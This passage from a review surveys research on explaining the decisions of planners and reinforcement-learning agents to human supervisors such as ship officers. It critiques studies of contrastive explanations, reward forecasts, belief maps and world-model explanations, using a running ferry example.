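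Gong and Zhang estimate p_H by showing people pairs of clips, asking which behaviour is more expected, and fitting a second reward function to the answers. They tested the method on four simulated navigation tasks, with simulated observers who held false beliefs. Reaching the goal was worth 100 points. In three tasks, their agent earned between 0.9 and 1.9 points less than an agent trained on reward alone. In the fourth it earned slightly more, probably because training is imperfect. These losses are small, but the researchers tuned λ by hand, and a single expert's false belief could reduce the reward much more in practice.

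In two of the tasks, the observer believed that the agent would slip on ice but could cross sand easily. The agent took the sand when it was only slower, but when sand would have trapped it, it took the ice, contrary to the observer's expectation. This is sensible, but it means the agent still surprises people when their beliefs are most dangerously wrong, which is also when an unnecessary intervention would do the most harm.

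A small driving study brought in real people. A car ahead slows suddenly on a sleet-covered road, where braking works badly. Of 14 participants who helped train the agents, 12 expected the brakes to work well. Eleven others then rated three agents out of 10:

| Agent trained on | What it did | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | Steered into the other lane at once | 5.0 |
| Human expectations alone | Braked in its lane and came dangerously close | 5.9 |
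| Both | Braked first, then changed lane | 7.6 |

Participants gave the lowest average rating to the agent that had acted most effectively. They knew about the sleet but apparently still thought braking was the safe response. With so few raters, the gap between 5.0 and 5.9 could easily be chance, but there is no sign that they preferred the sound manoeuvre to the risky one. They rated the compromise highest, although it used some of the available distance on braking that did little and may have left them believing that braking works on sleet.

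Air traffic researchers see similar drawbacks in matching a system to a person's style. Westin warns that people can come to trust such a system regardless of how well it performs. Controllers also hand traffic over to one another, and a solution tailored to one may puzzle the next. Westin and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, starting with advice in the controller's own style and moving gradually towards better solutions as trust grows. Always limiting an agent to what experts expect could rule out strong but surprising choices, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

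### Explaining only the surprises

The alternative is to let the agent act unusually and explain itself when it does. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, first asked when people want such explanations. Thirty-three students and academics read about a kitchen robot that did something unexpected. In one scenario, a user asks the robot to put used cups in the dishwasher, and it goes first to the dishwasher instead of the table. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

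Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. The fitted formula, odds = 0.22 × 3.3^surprise, implies that 42% of people who were not surprised at all (surprise = 1) would want an explanation, as would 89% of those in the middle of the scale (surprise = 3). Surprise is therefore a good predictor of who wants an explanation, but relying on it would miss a fair number of people who want one. The survey provides little evidence about routine behaviour because every scenario was meant to be surprising.

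Participants then rated explanations from 1 to 5 for usefulness. They preferred those that gave only the circumstances behind the action (4.4), such as that the dishwasher was closed and the robot could not open it with its hands full. A longer list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.9. Naming only the overall goal scored 1.6, presumably because the user had set that goal.

Wang and colleagues turned these findings into two algorithms. The first decides when to explain:

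1. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that the user expects to come next.
2. Before it carries out a plan, it checks each step against the list for the step before.
3. If a step is missing from the list, the robot marks it for explanation and adds it to the list, on the assumption that the user will expect it next time.

The second algorithm decides what to include by collecting the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan and any larger plan that this one serves. It then looks ahead to the first step that will change one of those conditions, and reports the conditions together with the steps up to that point. For the dishwasher, it reports that the door is closed and that the robot is going there to open it. This covers more than the robot's next move, and it comes straight from the robot's plan, so it should be faithful. But the method needs plans that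 a programmer has written in advance, and a learned policy has no such list of conditions.

The researchers ran the algorithms only in a simulated household and did not test them with users. The survey measured what people like to be told, which may differ from what helps them recognise a fault.

The rule for detecting surprise is also too simple for most safety-critical work, because it depends only on which action follows which. The ferry has two actions, holding course and turning right, so there are only four possible pairs. If its lists started empty, it would explain each pair once and then nothing more. The officer would get no explanation when a faulty sensor caused a turn, because the ferry had turned right earlier, and she might take the lack of one to mean that the turn was routine. A better rule would have to predict what she expects in each situation, taking into account how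 close the other ships are and what she believes about the ferry.

The Irish controllers usually answered within five or six seconds, so an explanation would also have to be short enough to read in that time. It would reach them just when they had begun to suspect a fault, so confirmation bias could affect how they read it.

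## Ship officers judging an automatic avoidance manoeuvre

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) gave four experienced officers a choice close to the one in the ferry example. A collision-avoidance system proposed a turn, and the officer either approved it or took control. Each proposal came with contrastive explanations. The system was a planner, not a learned policy, and engineers had written the cost function it used to compare routes, so the researchers could take the explanations directly from that function.

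### How the planner picks a route

The planner starts from the course and speed that the autopilot would follow. It tries a range of changes to them, simulates the route that each change would produce, and predicts where the other ships will go. It then adds up the costs of each route and proposes the cheapest:

total cost = collision risk + breaches of the collision regulations + course deviation + …

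The full sum has seven parts, including departures from the autopilot's speed and changes from the planner's previous choice.

Each proposal comes with two foils: the original route and a manoeuvre that an officer might have expected, such as a turn to port (left) or a reduction in speed. For the second foil, the software looks at the candidate routes of that type and selects the one it ranks best. The researchers had picked the type for each encounter, so officers could not choose it.

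For each foil, the software finds the parts of the cost on which the proposed route does better and reports only the largest saving:

reported part = the part f with the largest f(foil) − f(proposed route)

The software then translates the result into terms that seafarers use. It expresses collision risk as the distance at which the ships will pass, and a breach of the regulations as the number of the rule broken.

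### Seven points reported, three left out

Suppose the planner compares two routes with these invented costs:

| Route | Collision risk | Course deviation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Original | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The officer reads that the proposed route passes the other ship at a safer distance, which saves 7 points. The explanation omits the 3 points lost on course deviation. If that loss were 6 points, the totals would be 8 and 9, and the planner would choose the turn by only one point. The officer would read the same explanation, so she can't tell from it whether the choice was obvious or marginal.

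The software can always report some improvement, even for a bad proposal, because a route with a lower total must be lower on at least one part of that total. If the radar detects a ship that isn't there, the planner will propose a turn to avoid it, and the explanation will give a safer passing distance as the reason. Like the bright patch on the cargo ship, this kind of reason appears with both sound and faulty turns, so it should barely change the officer's mind, but she can still count it as support for whatever she already believes about the planner.

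One argument for leaving things out of the explanation is that an officer has limited time to read and can see the detour for herself, on a map of all three routes and in a table of their courses and speeds. But she can't see how heavily the planner weighs the detour against the risk, and a breach of the regulations may be hard to spot on a map. Adding the largest loss would take only a few more words, such as "passes the cargo ship at a safer distance, but goes 30 degrees off course". This would reveal marginal choices, but not the phantom ship.

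Jose and colleagues did not compare one-sided explanations with two-sided ones or record beforehand what the officers would have done. The claim that one-sided explanations strengthen confirmation bias is therefore still a guess, although the mechanism is plausible.

### Five seconds at a time

The vessel follows the chosen route for only five seconds before the planner runs again. Jose and colleagues acknowledge that the displayed routes represent immediate decision steps, not complex long-term manoeuvres. The line on the map shows where the current choice would lead, but the planner may change course many times before the vessel gets there.

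An explanation that appeared as the turn began would leave the officer little time to read it. The software therefore runs the encounter forward:

1. It simulates the vessel and the surrounding ships for five seconds.
2. It runs the planner again in the predicted situation.
3. It repeats these steps until the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed, or until it reaches a time limit beyond which predictions are less reliable.
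4. If it finds a departure, it produces the explanations for that moment.

If the first departure comes on the twelfth repetition, the officer has about a minute's warning. This is useful, but she learns only when the manoeuvre will start, not how it will unfold. A ten-minute manoeuvre would involve 120 separate decisions, so she would need information about multiple steps to judge it as a whole.

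The forecast also depends on what the other ships do. In the study, the researchers programmed them to sail in straight lines, and the planner had their exact positions. At sea, another ship might turn during that minute and make the explanation out of date before the officer finishes reading it.

### Four officers and four encounters

Each officer watched videos of four simulated encounters on a ferry route in calm conditions. They could pause and rewind before they accepted or declined the proposal.

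| Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| One ship, head-on | 4 | 0 |
| One ship, crossing | 4 | 0 |
| Two ships, head-on | 1 | 3 |
| Two ships, crossing | 3 | 1 |

In the third encounter, three officers wanted to contact the other ships and make a different manoeuvre that would break one of the regulations. The interface apparently showed that manoeuvre as its alternative, so they could see the comparison when they rejected the proposal. But the planner's comparison assumed that nobody would contact the other ships. The paper doesn't report how either manoeuvre would have ended, so it is unclear whether rejecting the proposal was an unnecessary intervention or good seamanship. One officer said that seeing the alternative had made the proposal easier to accept.

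The officers generally rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, but were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to accept or decline a proposal. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the map made the reason clear. Another thought explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved. Overall, though, the ratings suggested that explanations made it harder to react quickly, which the researchers interpret as a sign of extra workload. Three officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves, and one pointed out that ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision.

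Four officers can reveal a problem that the designers overlooked, such as the need to talk to other ships, but four is too few to show how common the problem is. Even if they were a random sample of officers, three refusals out of four would be consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

The study has other gaps that a larger sample wouldn't have fixed. No officer judged the encounters without explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations changed any decisions. The paper describes no deliberately faulty proposals, so it gives no evidence that officers would have caught one. Jose and colleagues also warn that the novelty of the explanations may have raised the ratings. They conclude that the study "demonstrated" that the explanations are effective, which is more than it can support.

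### When the right turn is to the left

A larger experiment did include faulty advice, though its participants were students, not officers. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 psychology students steered a simulated ship with help from a decision aid. The aid compared a left turn with a right turn. It added up each turn's penalties for passing too close, for inefficiency and for breaking the collision regulations, and recommended the turn with the smaller total. The students had learned to pass behind the other ship, which meant turning right, but sometimes a left turn was better overall.

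| Correct advice | Followed | Average passing distance when followed | When rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 82% | 63.2 pixels | 24.3 pixels |
| Turn left | 61% | 50.9 pixels | 42.7 pixels |

The correct left turns broke a familiar rule, and the students rejected 39% of them. Each rejection made the passage less safe by only about 8 pixels on average, compared with 39 pixels when they rejected a correct right turn. They saw a score after every encounter, so some may have learned that ignoring a left turn made little difference.

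The students were not much better at spotting bad advice. They followed 68% of the aid's wrong turns and 72% of its correct ones, so the direction of the advice mattered more than whether it was right. However, the aid gave each student only four wrong turns.

The instructions told students that the aid took the regulations into account. Pharmer and colleagues believe this helped, because students in an earlier experiment, whose aid did not account for the regulations, had followed only 48% of left turns. But their introduction gives 63% for what seems to be the same figure, which would mean no improvement. The aid's formula had also changed between the experiments, so any gain can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

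The idea is still worth testing properly. Someone who sees the aid recommend a left turn will immediately notice that it breaks the rule. If the explanation mentions only a safer passing distance, she is left wondering whether the aid took the rule into account, and a two-sided explanation would show that it did. Displaying the aid's confidence doesn't seem to be enough. In a second experiment with 56 students, those who saw a confidence percentage followed 75% of recommended turns and the others followed 72%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

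### Navigators who could see the reasoning

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested how 34 navigators interpreted information from an automatic collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

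More information improved the navigators' situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next) without increasing their mental workload. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. Complex traffic made the task harder, although with enough information the navigators understood the system's reasoning as well as they did in simpler traffic.

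This may explain the apparent disagreement with Jose and colleagues about workload. Their questionnaire asked how explanations affected the ability to react quickly, and they took the answers as a sign of workload. Both studies could have found that explanations take time to read even when they don't feel like hard work. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution about using such displays when time is short.

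Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that the research included observing and interviewing 11 navigators and designing the interface in workshops with five, so the displays had a good chance of suiting their users. Other displays have had less consistent results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review from the same project, found that most studies of situation awareness reported improvements, but some had mixed results that depended on how designers presented the information.

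Understanding a system is also different from knowing when to overrule it. The navigators' task was to interpret the displays, not to decide whether to take over. The three officers who declined the proposal in the head-on encounter may have understood the planner well and still preferred to call the other ships.

### Shorter explanations of rule-based agents

The planner's explanations leave out what counts against its choice. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) instead leaves out what the chosen action and the foil have in common. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, like the kitchen robot that explained its surprising actions, choose among plans that a programmer wrote in advance rather than following a learned policy.

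In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, the answer needs only two parts, that it had a card and that it prefers using its own. The other four would be true whichever card it used. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans, contrastive explanations like this one stayed about the same length even as full explanations grew beyond ten parts.

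Winikoff then recruited members of the public online and analysed answers from 104 of them. They read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone, and received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none.

People who read contrastive explanations trusted both the robot and the drone more than people who read full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones; for the drone, it was 3.67 and 3.17. In two of the six scenarios, people given no explanation were more convinced that the system had acted correctly than people given a full one. Contrastive explanations were not significantly better than none on this measure. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

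Greater trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. The systems in this experiment worked correctly, so a short explanation that raised trust was harmless. The same explanation might also make people trust a faulty system, and the experiment could not detect that.

People preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios, full ones in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. The choice of foil may partly explain this. In one scenario, the explanation covered why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. If people instead wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment, the useful answer was that the pancake was ready, but the software had removed that reason because it applied to both ways of flipping. For the same reason, it makes sense that the officers wanted to choose their own alternatives.

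### Learned agents for docking and steering

A learned policy has no list of costs written by an engineer, so researchers have to explain it in other ways. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2021) studied an agent that had learned to dock a vessel in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The agent takes in nine numbers, such as the vessel's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle, and sets the force of three thrusters and the angle of two of them.

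The researchers trained a decision tree to imitate the agent. The tree sorts situations into groups and applies a simple formula to each, which multiplies every input x by a weight w and adds up the results. An input's score is its share of the total:

score = w·x ÷ sum of the sizes of all the w·x terms

If three inputs contribute 6, −3 and 1 to a thruster's force, their scores are 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1.

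A follow-up paper, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2021), presents separate displays for developers and seafarers. Developers get plots of every input, action and score throughout a docking run, which they can take their time to study. A seafarer who may have to intervene gets a picture of the vessel with the thrusters' forces drawn on it, and scores for only distance to the berth, velocity, obstacles and heading.

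To produce those four scores, the software ignores plus and minus signs and adds the scores for all five controls. A seafarer can therefore tell from a high obstacle score that the quay mattered, but not which way it influenced the manoeuvre. The researchers also warn against confusing a score with the input's value, since a high score for velocity doesn't mean the vessel is moving fast.

The scores describe the tree that imitates the agent, so they are only as faithful as the imitation. The best tree's average error was between 1.3% and 2.2% of each control's range, down from about 8 or 9% in the earlier paper. But small errors can add up, and the trees docked the vessel less successfully than the agent did. The scores can also change abruptly when the vessel moves from one of the tree's groups to another, because the tree switches to a different formula. A seafarer might mistake this for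 a change in the agent's decision.

Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, built more of the explanation into the agent. Their agent learned to steer towards a destination past up to six other ships. Its Q-value is the sum of separate values for reaching the destination and for avoiding each ship, so a display can show which ships the agent treats as dangerous. The agent also gives each ship an attention weight, which reflects how strongly that ship affects the agent's steering.

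Attention weights alone can mislead because they always add up to 1, so one ship can receive nearly all the attention even when none is dangerous. In one simulation, an overtaking ship did so after all the risky encounters were over. The researchers therefore multiply each ship's attention by its avoidance value and call the result the agent's "intention". The result measures only how much each ship matters to the agent's current decision, but an officer could easily take "intention" to mean the course the agent plans to follow.

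The researchers also tried to infer the agent's intention from how much each Q-value changed compared with sailing straight ahead. In the encounter where they compared the two methods, the results followed different trends for about five minutes. An officer who saw both results could pick whichever matched her own view of the encounter.

Neither team tested its displays on officers. Gjærum and colleagues say theirs should be evaluated by developers and seafarers. Yoshioka and Hashimoto call for experts to help compare their two methods. They also describe their system as comprehensible to seafarers, but no seafarer has confirmed this.

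## Explanations that show what the agent expects over many steps

The explanations for ships' officers mostly concerned a single decision, even when a planner had simulated the encounter ahead of time to give early warning. This is a problem when an action makes sense only because of what follows it. For example, a driver who leaves a clear motorway one exit early looks lost to anyone who doesn't know there is a traffic jam ahead. Researchers have developed several ways to show what a learned agent expects over many steps, but have done much less to find out whether people understand these explanations.

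### A detour that looks like a mistake

Suppose the ferry can go straight through a busy channel or take a detour around it. Its agent expects these rewards over the next four steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | −2 | −1 | 0 | 13 | 10 |
| Direct route | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Detour's lead so far | −5 | −9 | −11 | 1 | |

An officer who sees only the first step has good reason to suspect a fault, because the direct route is 5 points better there. Over all four steps, the detour is better by 1 point, but it falls further behind until the last step and trails by 11 points after three. An officer who takes over at that point has already taken the detour's losses and may miss the gain that would make up for them.

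From the two Q-values, 10 and 9, she could tell that the agent prefers the detour, but not that the whole benefit comes at the end. The Q-values also depend on the discount factor, which the designers set to control how much distant rewards count. Here it is 1. If it were 0.9, the detour would be worth about 6.6 and the direct route about 8.0, so the agent would go straight through the channel.

### Recording where the agent expects to go

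In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau and colleagues prove that, in general, you can't work out an agent's expected future from its Q-values after ordinary training. In their counterexample, an agent starts at a point where it can go up or down, and neither move earns a reward. At both the upper and lower points, one action earns 2 and the other earns 1.

The agent can earn 2 by either route, so the starting point is worth 2 whether it plans to go up or down. Two agents with opposite plans would have the same value there, so a method that uses only that value cannot tell them apart. The same ambiguity can arise wherever there is more than one best policy. It gets worse in longer chains of decisions, because more possible futures add up to the same number.

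The proof doesn't rule out running the agent in a simulator to see what it does. But what an agent does can differ from what it learned to expect. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience, and it played too cautiously. A simulation of its play would show the caution, but their method also showed that the agent was cautious because it expected to go bust more often than a well-trained agent did.

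The method builds a belief map, H, while the agent learns. For each action in each state, the map records how often the agent expects to be in every other state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. The agent updates its Q-values and its map together:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α·[1(s, a) + γ·H(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the best action there, and α sets how far each new experience shifts the estimate. The first line is ordinary Q-learning. The second replaces the reward r with 1(s, a), which counts one visit to the current state and action.

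If the map and the Q-values both start at zero, they always match, meaning that multiplying each expected visit count by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly the Q-value. The sum and the Q-value are equal at the start, and each update changes both in the same way, so they stay equal.

For the detour, the map would show one expected visit to each of four stretches of water, and the rewards would add up to 10. If the agent expected to reach the last stretch only nine times in ten, the map would show 0.9 there. The detour's Q-value would then be 8.7, lower than the direct route's. An officer could see from the map that the case for the detour depends on reaching that last stretch.

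In a taxi simulation, the agent had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Early in the trip, its map showed several overlapping routes, which narrowed to one as the taxi drove on. To produce a contrastive explanation, the researchers subtracted the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one. In one case this revealed two equally good routes, an example of the ambiguity in the proof. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

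The method has to run during training, and the maps are large. The taxi has 500 states and six actions, so it needs 3,000 Q-values but 9 million map entries. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best on small problems that are easy to draw. They suggest recording human concepts, such as whether a chess piece is pinned, instead of raw states, but they did not test this. A belief map also adds up visits over time, so it shows where the agent expects to go but not when.

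The guarantee fails for neural networks because they start with random values, so the map and the Q-values don't match at the beginning. The researchers therefore warn that a deep Q-network's map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and, in extreme cases, to hold the wrong party accountable. Even an accurate map describes only one trained agent. If a ferry company retrained its agent, the old map might no longer apply, even if the training was similar.

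### Spreading a Q-value over time

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduces Temporal Reward Decomposition, a method that shows when an agent expects rewards, but not where. It replaces each Q-value with a list of the expected reward at each of the next N steps, followed by one number for all later steps. These numbers add up to the ordinary Q-value.

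In their introductory example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, it expects:

| | Now | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The Q-values are close, but one route pays steadily and the other pays once at the end.

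The network learns its list by comparing it with the list it produces one step later. A reward that is three steps away now should be two steps away after the next move. The targets for each update are therefore:

- **First number:** the reward the agent has just received.
- **Each later number:** γ times the number one place earlier in the list for the next state.
- **Last number:** γ times the sum of the last two numbers in the list for the next state.

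Training then reduces the squared difference between each number and its target. When the researchers compared only the totals, the individual numbers did not converge to the correct values.

The method was tested on Atari games with lists of 40 steps. In one Space Invaders scene, the agent was confident of earning rewards about 6 and 15 steps ahead, but less certain about the timing of the third and fourth rewards. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent expected a reward sooner if it fired immediately than if it did nothing, but the two forecasts were the same after that. Someone who thought the agent had missed its chance by not firing could see that the delay barely reduced its expected reward.

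In these games the agent received rewards of 0 or 1, so an expected reward of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of receiving 1. Expected reward can't be read as a probability in this way when rewards differ in size. In the first ferry example, each minute lost the agent 1 point and a close pass lost it 100. An expected reward of −2 could mean a two-minute delay or a 2% chance of a close pass, and the officer would respond very differently to each.

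Towers and colleagues also drew separate saliency maps for near and distant rewards. In Breakout, the map for the next reward was brightest on the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. They note that this matches what people would expect. But the claim that Breakout agents aim at tunnels was also plausible, and it failed when Atrey and colleagues moved the wall.

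Developers have to retrain the agent to use the method. The researchers shortened the retraining by training new networks to imitate existing agents. The new agents scored about as well as the old ones. In Breakout, for example, the new agent scored 399 and the old one 387. Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, partly because of the imitation.

Looking further ahead takes more outputs. Grouping the steps takes fewer outputs but hides detail. Grouping them in pairs shows the detour as −3 and 13, and the direct route as 6 and 3. If the list showed only the first three steps separately, the officer would see −2, −1 and 0, followed by 13 at some unspecified later time.

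### Forecasting events instead of points

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets users choose which outcome to forecast. For each future step, it estimates the outcome's expected value if the agent takes a certain action now and then follows its policy. If the outcome is an event, such as running out of fuel, the estimate is the probability that it happens at that step. An officer could then see a 2% chance of a close pass instead of an expected reward of −2.

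The method first learns Q_h, the expected total of the outcome over the next h steps, and then finds the outcome at each step by subtraction:

Q_h(s, a) ← Q_h(s, a) + α·[o + γ·Q_{h−1}(s′, a′) − Q_h(s, a)]

outcome at step h = (Q_h − Q_{h−1}) ÷ γ^{h−1}

Here o is the outcome just observed, a′ is the action the policy chooses next, and Q_0 is zero. For the detour, the totals over one to four steps are −2, −3, −3 and 10. Subtracting each total from the next, starting with Q_0, recovers −2, −1, 0 and 13. Learning totals first lets the method use records of exploratory actions that the policy would not take, which it needs to forecast what would follow from a foil.

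In the experiments, the researchers trained these forecasts after the policy had finished learning. The forecasts don't contradict the impossibility proof, because they come from new experience of running the policy, not from its Q-values. But they describe what is likely to happen, not what the agent learned to expect, so they would not have revealed the blackjack agent's mistaken expectation.

The researchers tested the method on a taxi that uses one unit of fuel per move and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic each time. In one situation, with 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed the taxi collecting its passenger at step 4 or 5 and arriving at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling between steps 4 and 12 and collecting the passenger from about step 18. An observer who didn't know how much fuel the trip needed might mistake the long visit to the gas station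 for a fault.

In another situation, the policy ranked moving south highest, which led to a quick pickup but about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east meant refuelling first, but it took longer and carried a comparable overall risk, so south scored better. A supervisor might still object to a plan with an even chance of failure. The forecast shows her the risk she needs to judge, though not whether the policy is right. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that developers could use such forecasts to adjust the penalty for failure. An earlier method by van der Waa and colleagues showed only the most likely future, so it could have left out the possibility of running out of fuel.

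The cost is a separate set of estimates for every type of event, each covering every action and future step. The researchers trained six sets, for events such as pickup, refuelling and failure. They call the resulting explanations "reliable and trustworthy" because the average squared errors were tiny, all below 0.001. The largest errors were not tiny:

| Event | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, other actions |
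|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Getting stuck in traffic | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The estimated chance of running out of fuel after an action the policy rejected was off by as much as 34 percentage points. In five of the six types of event, the largest errors were bigger for rejected actions than for chosen ones, so a contrastive explanation may be least accurate about the action the policy rejected. The errors the researchers noticed were mainly underestimates, because every estimate starts at zero. An error in forecasting a failure is therefore likely to make a plan look safer than it is. The experiments were all in simulation, and nobody had to use the forecasts.

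### Guessing an agent's goal

Towers did test forecasts on people, in two user surveys included in his doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (2025). In the first, people rated different explanations and said which they preferred. The second tested whether explanations helped people work out what an agent was trying to do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) also reports the second survey.

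The researchers trained four agents to play Ms Pacman, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 online participants a scene from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each participant answered four questions with each of four types of explanation.

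| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating for ease (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did after a similar scene | 53.0% | 3.23 |
| Chart and written summary of rewards expected over 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 |
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 2.72 |

The two explanations that covered the future did best. However, most of the reward chart's advantage came from one goal, losing a life. Only the agent with that goal expected negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus signs. With the chart, they identified it 50.5% of the time, but did little better than chance on the other three goals.

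The video was also the only explanation that showed movement, so its coverage of the future may not fully explain its success. One participant complained that the saliency maps "don't show the chronology of movement". A fairer test would compare a video of the next second with a video of the next ten seconds. The question also favoured explanations that show future steps, because a goal usually takes many steps to achieve. Someone who wanted to know whether the agent had noticed a nearby ghost might do better with a saliency map.

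People judged their own understanding poorly. With saliency maps, they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those were right. With the sentence about the next action, their most confident answers were the least accurate, at 21%. Accuracy generally rose with confidence only for the video. Ratings for ease did not match accuracy either. The sentence about the next action was rated second-highest, although people did hardly better than chance with it. The reward chart was rated lowest but had the second-highest accuracy. As Towers himself points out, this undermines the evidence from the first survey, which relied on ratings.

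Participants also seem to have interpreted explanations to fit what they thought was sensible. With saliency maps, they recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life only 16% of the time, and most often said it was eating dots. When they saw only the next action, they chose survival 144 times and eating dots 111 times, although each was correct 100 times. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe the agent was pursuing these goals rather than trying to die.

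This cannot be the full explanation, because participants chose losing a life 86 times and eating energy pills and ghosts, a sensible goal, only 59 times. The agents for surviving and for eating dots also had the same best action in some scenes, which Towers discusses as another factor. The researchers did not record what participants expected beforehand, so they can't separate confirmation bias from reasonable guessing.

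Nobody in the survey had to say whether an action was a mistake or decide whether to take over. Towers adds that people may treat games more playfully than decisions with serious consequences, so it is unclear whether the results apply to fields such as healthcare.

### A picture of what was missing

In Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, the explanation shows what would have had to be different for the agent to act as the user expected. A world model is a network that has learned to predict what will happen after each action. Some agents learn one during training so that they can practise on imagined experience. The researchers added a second model that works backwards, and the two together produce an explanation in three steps:

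1. The user names the action she expected.
2. The forward model predicts the state that this action would have led to.
3. The reverse model works back from that state to a picture of the situation in which the agent would have chosen the expected action.

The reverse model learns from the forward model's training recordings, played backwards. Developers therefore have to train a second network alongside the agent's own, each with 25 million parameters.

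In a hypothetical example, a user doesn't realise that the colour of a pallet affects a robot's behaviour. A picture showing a pallet of a different colour would show her what to change. She can't retrain the robot, but she can move the pallet. The method explains a single action by showing the situation that should have come before it, rather than forecasting a long series of steps.

The researchers tested it on 70 people, using an agent that made coffee in a game-like world with odd ingredients such as lava. Participants watched four videos in which the agent failed because somebody had removed, moved or blocked an object. They had to identify the object and what had happened to it, and had a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both correctly. The 33 people in the control group saw each video and four still images from it. The other 37 also saw, next to each image, a generated picture of what the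 agent would have needed to see.

According to Singh and colleagues, the pictures significantly improved people's understanding of why the agent had failed. People who saw the pictures were also more satisfied, trusted the agent more and found the task less demanding.

The result is encouraging because participants had to find a cause, not just rate an explanation. But they could do so largely by comparing two pictures to see which object was missing or out of place. A ship's officer would seldom have such an easy comparison, because the cause of a surprising turn may be a combination of speeds and distances. The control group also received no other kind of explanation, so the study can't show whether the pictures work better than a saliency map or a forecast.

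All four videos showed failures, which the researchers made more likely by training the agent in a kitchen where nothing ever moved. The study therefore did not test whether people would recognise sound but surprising behaviour. The increase in trust is also a mixed result, since the agent had just failed four times.

### When the forecast is wrong

A forecast can be wrong in two ways. The display may misstate what the agent expects, as a deep Q-network's belief map might, and so mislead the supervisor. Or the display may be accurate but the agent may expect the wrong thing, as the cautious blackjack player does. Seeing this second kind of error can help a supervisor. If the ferry's forecast depends on a clear stretch of water and the officer can see a ship anchored there, she has a specific reason to doubt the plan.

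The detour is better by only 1 point, so if the agent has overestimated the last reward by 2, the direct route was the right choice. That reward is also the furthest away, and forecasts tend to become less certain with distance. An officer who saw only the four expected rewards could not tell whether 13 was almost certain or a rough guess. Ruggeri and colleagues propose adding confidence intervals, but have not yet done so.

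### Too much to read

Showing 40 expected rewards for each of two actions gives the ferry's officer 80 numbers to read in a minute. In the Ms Pacman survey, several people said the reward chart was hard to interpret, and one did not see what it had to do with the game. Anderson and colleagues had earlier found that the people who saw the most information in their strategy game ran out of time most often.

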